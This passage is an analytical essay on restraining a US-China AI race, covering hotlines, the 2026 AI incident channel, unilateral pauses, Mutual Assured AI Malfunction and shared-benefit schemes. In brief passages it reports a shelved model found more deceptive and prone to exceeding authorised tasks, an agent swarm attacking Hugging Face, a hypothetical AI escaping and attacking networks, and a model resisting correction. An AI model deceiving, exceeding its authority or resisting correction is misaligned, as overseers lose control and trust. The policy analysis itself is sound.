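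None of these bargains limited AI. To get a cap on training in exchange for looser chip controls, the United States would have to offer something China wants, and China's lack of interest in the H20 suggests that second-best chips are no longer enough. Lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory would be worth much more to Beijing. But lithography machines would keep making chips for years after China broke the agreement, whereas the United States could deliver chips in instalments and stop if inspectors found a violation.

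Even if the United States supplied chips to China in stages in exchange for limits on AI development, the chips could undermine those limits. With more chips, China could break the limits and catch up with a paused United States sooner, leaving less time to respond.

Rented computing power avoids much of this difficulty. The chips could stay in a third country, where inspectors could watch them and the host could switch them off. Under the November rule, Washington could license Chinese use above 12,000,000 units in stages as China accepted checks on its own data centres. But China would depend on machines its rival could turn off, which its policy since 2025 has tried to avoid. It might accept that for extra capacity to serve customers, but is unlikely to do so for the research it considers most important.

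China would also need to believe that the offer would last. American policy on the H20 reversed twice in four months, and a later president could withdraw any licence. Some senators want Congress to review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such reviews would make concessions harder to grant, but Beijing might trust a concession that passed review more than a president's promise.

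## Restraint without a treaty

A government can restrain itself without anyone else's consent, just as it can restrain a rival with export controls. A treaty usually takes years, whereas a government can begin restraining itself within days, but it can also stop just as quickly.

Unilateral restraint means giving something up regardless of what the rival does, as Nixon did with biological weapons. Under reciprocal restraint, each side holds back on the often unwritten understanding that the other will too. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or notification, that reduces the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms.

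| | What it can change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral restraint** | The state's own weapons, and perhaps its rival's fears | The rival's programme |
| **Reciprocal restraint** | What both sides build or deploy | Either side's ability to resume, and suspicions of cheating |
| **Confidence-building measures** | The risk of accidents and misread intentions | How much either side builds, and how fast |

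How much restraint can achieve depends on the rivals' incentives. A visible act of restraint might be enough to persuade both sides to stop if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither restraint by one side nor a hotline removes the reason to race.

### Cold War precedents

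During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried text, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. The hotline did nothing to slow the build-up of weapons, but during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting.

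The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved but did not limit how many either navy could build. Crews had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing vessel. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common, though in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

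Those rules covered conduct that each crew could see and photograph. The nearest equivalent for AI would be rules for drones and uncrewed ships that meet in places such as the South China Sea. Rules about what happens inside a data centre would be much harder to enforce this way.

Only one of the three main precedents, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, reduced arsenals. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control thousands of short-range Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By some estimates the initiatives took as many as 17,000 weapons out of service. There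 were no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not finishing some of the promised cuts.

The initiatives succeeded partly because the weapons had lost much of their military value and both governments feared losing control of them. An earlier attempt at reciprocal restraint went worse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with almost no warning, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Soviet preparations must have begun while the moratorium was still in force.

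By this reasoning, the United States and China would find it easiest to give up a use of AI that neither much wants. Their first joint statement on the subject concerned such a use.

### The US-China record since 2024

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement does not cover software that advises the person making that decision.

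Officials from the two countries had held an AI dialogue in Geneva that May. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a specialised way to manage risk, while China seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks. If that difference persists, China may value having a dialogue more than any particular result.

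Accounts differ on the outcome of the next step, Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* states that the two leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed the idea but did not formalise it.

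*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that the two governments were preparing the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, which China called groundless. The next day *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and chief American negotiator, had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

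In New York on 20 September, he proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of wider trade consultations.

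Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, while the Chinese text uses AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese statements have continued to use AI.

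Leaders at the summit also promised faster work on crisis communication between the armed forces. There is evidence of follow-up in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), which carries a Chinese defence ministry statement that officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

The accounts differ most on Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November. It lasted an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and fell on the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him describing a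 narrower promise, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "under human control".

The accounts are compatible, since Xi may have agreed to more than Chinese state media published. But the evidence for the military understanding comes mainly from one American official, who gave two versions of it. A drone that chose its own target would break the promise under the first version, but might not under the second, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

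### The November exchange and what nobody can check

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the next round as set for that month. There appears to be no public report of a session by early December. The officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

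The missing session matters because the September announcement left the details to it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the US and China will discuss at November's AI dialogue"), from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, cites a person involved in the negotiations. It says the two sides had to define what counts as a serious risk or loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if one side stayed silent. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

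A channel also works only if the other side answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both times, China may have stayed silent to show anger, in which case a better telephone line would not have helped.

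Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system lacked any role for private firms. Without one, a government could send an alert about an AI incident only after a company had told it what happened, and companies have reasons to wait. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, the people best placed to explain the attack worked for two companies.

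Neither side could verify the other's promise about military decisions, even if both published the same text. A camera in a command post might show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer had thought about it. An army could have a person approve every decision and still leave nearly all the deciding to its software. Someone who approves 100 targets an hour, for example, has 36 seconds for each.

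### Lonergan's case for modest expectations

Lonergan argues that the September measures would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them. They do not provide for verification or enforcement, so she does not count them as arms control. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which could make each side's activities more transparent and help prevent a war neither intends.

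She sees enough common interest for that. Both governments want AI's military advantages, and both worry about its role in nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. China also regards AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, a concern the United States does not share. Beijing might therefore be least willing to report incidents it considers politically sensitive.

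The American and Chinese descriptions of the channel support her reading, since neither mentions a limit on anything. The absence of limits also makes the channel easier to set up. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't have to trust each other first, as long as they accept that they share vulnerabilities. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt warning through the channel might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. The warning would be much less persuasive if China suspected Washington of passing off a deliberate attack as an accident.

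### Promising not to use a decisive lead

Hotlines do little to stop a state from starting a war because it expects to fall too far behind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could ease this fear without giving up its lead. It could promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if it became strong enough to do so easily. They doubt that AI will make trampling possible, but a rival might still start a war to prevent it. They argue that the promise would serve American interests because such a war would badly hurt even the winner.

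The promise can be useful without being fully believable. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any country this much power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then trample China. Together these make a 12.5 per cent risk of China being trampled. Suppose also that sabotaging the American project would remove that risk but carry a 10 per cent chance of starting an equally bad war. Sabotage then looks better than waiting. If American reassurances lowered the third figure from 50 to 35 per cent, the risk would fall below 9 per cent and China would do better to wait. But if Chinese leaders were already certain of the first two, the reassurances would have to bring the third below 10 per cent to make waiting the better choice.

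An aggressive government has at least as much reason to appear restrained as a peaceful one. Suppose a peaceful United States would accept a loss of up to 20 units to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready, while an aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 100 because it meant to use the AI for conquest. A gesture of restraint that meant losing 15 units would not show which kind of government was making it, because both would be willing to make it.

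A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is more informative. If conquest is worth 100, a penalty of more than 100 deters an aggressive government and does not affect a peaceful one. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country that dominated the world would need other countries' goodwill less. They suggest that the United States could instead place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise. A deposit of 120 would be enough in this example, but not if AI made conquest worth 1,000. A dominant state might also be able to take its deposit back.

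Intentions can change too. Even if the present government were sincere, a 20 per cent chance at each election of bringing in one that would exploit the lead would mean a 49 per cent chance of at least one such government over three elections. Power may also change the people already in office, and in this scenario they would have more of it than any leader has ever held.

The most ambitious idea is what Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make trampling impossible. American developers could build models that lack the abilities needed for trampling or refuse to use them. A modest first step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave.

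A rival would have good reasons not to rely on this:

- Users often get models to do what their developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The American government could obtain the weights.
- Inspectors would have to rule out a second, secret model as well as check the known ones.
- A model that refused to design weapons could still produce discoveries that people turned into weapons.
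- Models help to build their successors, so each one would have to pass the guarantee on. A model that resisted any change to its guarantee might also resist attempts to correct its mistakes.

Patell and Guest accept most of these problems. They propose combining several weak measures with regular diplomacy to show that American aims have not changed. Their argument is most convincing when the rival is unsure what AI can do and so needs only a little reassurance, and least convincing when a decisive lead is close and reassurance matters most. Even a fully credible promise would leave both countries free to keep building, so it could help to stabilise the race but would not bound it. A government whose stated goal is "dominance" would also need unusually strong evidence to persuade Beijing that it did not want to dominate.

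The promise would also have to cover companies. Google DeepMind, a private firm, built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the program to the power of the American state.

### When one company holds back

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among those who signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers, from the Center for AI Safety, cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The reversal shows how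 little a voluntary promise binds a company once the promise becomes hard to keep, but not that keeping it would have made the world safer.

How much a pause delays the most advanced AI depends on who stops. If the leader is one month ahead of a rival that does all its own research, a six-month pause delays the most advanced AI by one month, and the rival leads for the other five. If the rival depends on copying, the delay is longer, as it is for the follower in Gan's model. A pause by a company in third place does not directly delay the frontier.

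A company that leaves the race could still reduce the pressure on everyone else. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for one set of values, the risk of disaster falls from 60 per cent with five teams to 50 per cent with four when no team knows anything about anyone's capability. But the teams in that model differ only in luck. If the most careful company leaves, the average winner becomes more reckless, and some or all of the benefit disappears. This is the best argument for a cautious company to stay in the race, but it also suits any company that already wants to stay.

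In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

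OpenAI's rivals did not visibly wait. Meta released new models on 12 October and Anthropic on 9 November. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI might have been second anyway, so the ranking does not show whether withholding the earlier model put the company behind. The episode shows that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes withhold a model, at least for a few weeks.

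A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research, and if that research drives progress, the frontier may move just as fast while outsiders see less of it. Restraint by one firm can keep a particular dangerous product off the market, and it may set a standard that regulators later apply to others. But it does little to slow the field unless the firm is well ahead and its rivals depend on copying it.

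### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Joint promises are meant to spare each company from holding back alone. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing of models "where appropriate". A signatory could therefore release a model without outside testing and argue that it was not appropriate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

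The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. It includes two of the leading American developers but neither of the governments that matter most, while the US-China channel includes both governments and no companies. Connecting the two could let an engineer who noticed a problem warn an official in the other country's government.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). No government has to follow the appeal, but it asks for more than the Paris Call does, because independent overseers could contradict what a company or state said about itself. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading,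 and Washington will be hard to persuade. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that the United States would resist measures that stifled AI's development.

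## Ways to make racing pointless

Governments that promise restraint still stand to gain from coming first. A race becomes unplayable only when they no longer gain by trying to win. Rivals might remove that incentive by threatening to sabotage any rush for the lead, by sharing what AI produces, or by making a lead less valuable to whoever holds it.

Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American project is six months from a system that would let the United States dominate any rival. China's best project is twelve months away. Even if China doubled its pace, it would only draw level. The same reasoning would apply to the United States if China were ahead.

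### Threatening to sabotage a sprint

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that states will disable a rival's AI project rather than let that rival dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If governments expect their own sprints to be sabotaged, they have little reason to start. States would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open attacks. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

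In the example, this works only if China finds the American project intolerable, detects it in time, can disable it and is willing to try. The United States must then give way instead of retaliating.

China would find a six-month American lead intolerable only if it expected the lead to be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt it would be, because China could stay close by stealing American models and its nuclear weapons would probably still deter an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI does the research. They add that a system nobody could control would threaten every country, including America's allies.

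The political scientist Michael Mazarr, writing in early 2026, expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. That is good evidence that China would not sabotage anyone today, but those opinions could change quickly. In crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

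Detection is easy in the example because China already knows the date. A real intelligence report would be much vaguer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives some reasons: developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they keep improving it after training. Automation of research is also gradual. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's tests already give conflicting results on whether AI progress has accelerated, so a foreign government would have trouble telling when a recursion had begun. A careful rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

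Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also think a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how severe the attack would have to be. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a government knows when its power grid has failed but may not know when foreign research has become dangerous.

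MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI, but that would be much closer to ordinary war. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that spies provide a starting point, since security at most AI companies is lax. This is plausible for now, but companies that feared sabotage would improve their security.

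China would also have to delay the American project by at least six months to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can do this because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres and fragile supply chains. MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model. An attack is also unlikely to reach all the hardware when several organisations run it. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. If each successful attack delayed the American project by two months, China would need three of them, and if each attack carried a 10 per cent risk of war, three would carry a 27 per cent risk.

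An attacker might not have to destroy much. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a government that suspected tampering might not trust its own models with military tasks.

Chinese leaders who could sabotage the project might still decide against it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Governments also regard training a model as legitimate and attacking a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence against it. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Washington and Beijing could sincerely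 hold these opposite views, and each would then blame the other for starting the fight.

The last claim is that the United States would yield. Rehman and his colleagues argue that halting a project is about as bad as losing it to sabotage, so a determined state may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that continuing would require costly protection, which would slow the project. They add that a state that also refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Delaney thinks the American public would care more about avoiding a world war than about dominating China. He also thinks China would probably have to limit its own AI development in return, since sabotaging America while racing ahead would invite escalation.

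Delaney groups the five claims into three and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese action will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. Even if the first were certain, it would be only 36 per cent.

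Some breaks in the chain would be more dangerous than others. If China isn't afraid, there is no crisis. If China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the result could be a major war. Delaney's figures, which are one analyst's judgements, imply a 17 per cent chance of such a refusal. MAIM could therefore fail as a deterrent and still lead to attacks.

### A threat against research

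The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but the two threats work very differently.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | A research programme that seems dangerous |
| **Timing** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
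| **Effect** | Devastates the attacker | Delays or disables the project |
| **Cost of waiting** | Low if the weapons can survive an attack | High if the rival is about to finish |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM does not require retaliation, or even knowing who carried out the sabotage. They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Mazarr objects that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

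Mazarr's objection is most serious when the opportunity to sabotage a project is about to disappear. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that the American project is decisive, and would lose 100 if it is. The risk of war makes any attack equivalent to a loss of 30 for China. An attack today has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. In three months China will know whether the danger is real, but by then the United States may have protected the project so well that an attack would have only a 30 per cent chance of stopping it.

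| China's choice | Expected loss if the project stays vulnerable | Expected loss if the United States protects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack now** | 40 | 40 |
| **Wait three months and attack only if the danger is real** | 25 | 50 |
| **Never attack** | 50 | 50 |

Attacking now gives China an expected loss of 40, made up of 30 for the attack and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 because the project is dangerous and survives. China does better to wait for evidence of whether the project is dangerous if it will stay vulnerable, but does better to attack at once if it expects the United States to protect the project, even though the project may be harmless.

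Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see an advantage in mutual threats, which slow both countries down instead of speeding them up as an ordinary race does. But they warn that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

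Staying vulnerable also brings risks and difficulties. The weaknesses that reassured China could help criminals or a third country steal a model, even though the same strategy calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that American AI has many duplicate parts and mostly belongs to private companies, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be physically and politically difficult. Russia is another problem because it can't keep up in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

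The threat would be safer if it applied earlier. MIRI suggests basing it on the production of advanced chips or on large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily than automated research. China would then object years before the decisive system was built, but this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would give way to inspections. MAIM is more convincing as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one, because with an agreement both sides would already have accepted where the limit was.

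Sabotage would make a sprint pointless only if the United States expected the sabotage to work nearly every time. Otherwise the contest would shift to hiding and protecting data centres, and a project that nobody could sabotage would be worth even more.

### The Baruch Plan

Sharing the gains from AI would give China a reason to leave the American project alone. In the example with a protected project, China attacks only if it expects to lose more than 75, so reliably compensating it for a little over a quarter of its loss would be enough to prevent an attack. If the United States promised to compensate China for half of the loss, China would have to believe there was more than a 50 per cent chance that the United States would keep its promise.

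The United States made an offer of this kind over the atomic bomb. In March 1946 a group led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread the plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could use those on theirs to start making bombs at about the same time. Seizure would therefore bring little advantage, which comes close to making the race unplayable.

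Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning nuclear weapons and destroying all existing bombs before any detailed system of inspection was set up. The United States had about nine bombs at the time, and it tested one at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, during the talks.

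In late December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go further without Soviet consent. Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor a few days before the vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

The order of steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. If the plan had collapsed at that point, the Americans would still have known how to build bombs, and the Soviets would have lost years of work. Most UN members also sided more with the United States than with the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders had reason to expect that an authority without a veto would rule against them.

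Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreigners inspect Soviet industry. Spies had already given his scientists much of what the Americans were offering to share. The United States would not give up its bombs first. The plan's failure is good evidence that an offer to share a decisive technology is hard to accept after one side has won the race, but only weak evidence that states can never share one.

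An American offer made six months before the decisive system was finished would have the same weakness, because China would have to stop its own project and admit inspectors while the United States kept a nearly finished system. Even if the Americans deleted the model, their researchers would remember how to build it. The offer would be much easier to accept if both countries were years from success and neither knew who would get there first.

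### Joint projects and guaranteed benefits

A joint project between the United States and China could place half of its computers in each country, an idea borrowed from the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. If either government seized its half, the other would still have an equal half. But the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, so it would be far ahead after a break-up unless the agreement also covered chips outside the project. The two countries would also have to agree on what the system was for and who could give it orders.

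Guaranteeing both countries access to the benefits would be simpler. Suppose a decisive system is worth 100 to its owner, with 60 coming from medicines, cheaper goods and faster growth, and 40 from power over rivals. Both countries could enjoy most of the 60, but they could not share the 40, because power over a rival disappears once the rival has it too. The guarantee would therefore reduce the prize for coming first from 100 towards 40, but governments that care mainly about military power would still race for what remained.

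The promise is also hardest to trust when it matters most, once one side is dominant. Mueller argues that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards give the receiver a reason to cooperate, but do little to bind a giver that no longer needs anything in return. If China received medicines and AI services through an American data centre, a dominant United States could cut off the supply. A copy of the model would be harder to take back, but it would also give China the military abilities that the United States wanted to keep to itself.

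Partners might make the promise easier to believe. Mueller suggests that even a project shared only among American allies could reassure Beijing if Beijing expected them to moderate American aims. The allies would need to hold something essential to the project, such as chips, data centres or part of the legal control, because seats on an advisory board would do little to reassure China.

### A cartel of leading powers

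In the same volume as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Firms in an ordinary cartel limit competition to protect their profits. This one would set common standards to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, such as separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since members could sell to governments at higher prices, keep access to valuable markets and get help paying for compliance.

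The proposal addresses the similarity between military and civilian systems, which makes AI inspections so intrusive. If an army's systems looked different from a hospital's, inspectors could check the army's without seeing everything about the hospital's. The group of members would also be small enough to negotiate quickly and, unlike the US-China alert channel, would include the firms that build the technology.

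It would help much less in the six-month example. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible, so they do not expect any state to gain a decisive lead. A civilian research model that became decisive might also carry no military marking until its owner decided to use it as a weapon. China would know more about American drones and missiles, but it still would not know what to do about the data centre.

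A cartel's members also have reasons to cheat, because each gains most by breaking the rules while the others keep them. Countries outside the cartel might see the standards as a way to keep the leaders ahead, and start their own projects. The contest would then shift to the outsiders, or members would compete over how much they could do without technically breaking the standards.

### Letting a lead disappear quickly

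A lead is worth less if rivals can soon copy it. Suppose each month ahead is worth 10 to the United States, and the expense and added risk of a sprint together amount to a loss of 30. The sprint is worthwhile if it brings a six-month lead, worth 60, but not if the lead lasts only two months. If China expected to match the American system within weeks, it would also have less reason to attack. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. They would have a reason to protect the American project at least until they had stolen the results.

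One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would do less damage than an attack on a data centre and would be easier to deny. But China would still depend on its spies, whom the United States would be trying to catch.

Copying may also be too slow if AI research speeds up sharply. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. If American systems doubled in ability every month, a two-month-old copy would be a quarter as capable as the latest system. Fast copying is therefore less effective against the runaway lead that governments fear most than against the ordinary leads of recent years.

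The contest could also shift from models to chips. If both countries had the same model, the one with more chips could run more copies of it, so both would have more reason to compete for factories and electricity. Export controls work against making racing pointless through copying, because they are meant to keep China from making full use of the models it copies.

Publishing a model's weights would be the fastest way to spread its abilities, but it would give them to everyone. In the same volume, James Fearon expects AGI to bring greater danger from individuals and small groups with weapons of mass destruction than from one great power conquering another. Giving a model only to a rival government would make winning the race less valuable without arming terrorists, but few governments would do this voluntarily. Wide release seems a poor way to end a race when the models could help make biological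 weapons.

### Making the loser harder to dominate

Better defences could make an American lead less frightening without giving China the same system. In the example with a protected project, suppose Chinese defences cut the loss from 100 to 20. China would then lose 10 on average if it never attacked and 32 if it attacked now, so it would wait even if it did not trust American intentions.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive a rival's progress instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's similar plan centres on protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing society to keep working after an attack. He would also have the United States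 and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, the opposite of MAIM.

Resilience could also change what it means to win. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes a long contest in which each country's score is the benefits it gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If the first country gained 100 from AI but lost 50 to accidents, it would finish behind a second country that gained 80 and lost 20, by 50 to 60. According to RAND's summary of the paper, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that lost the early race pull ahead later. This gives a government a selfish reason to be careful, unless the first system lets its owner end the contest.

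Six months would not be enough to rebuild a power grid or replace vulnerable military networks, so a government would have to begin building defences years before the warning, without knowing exactly what it was defending against. The American system might also find weaknesses faster than China could repair them.

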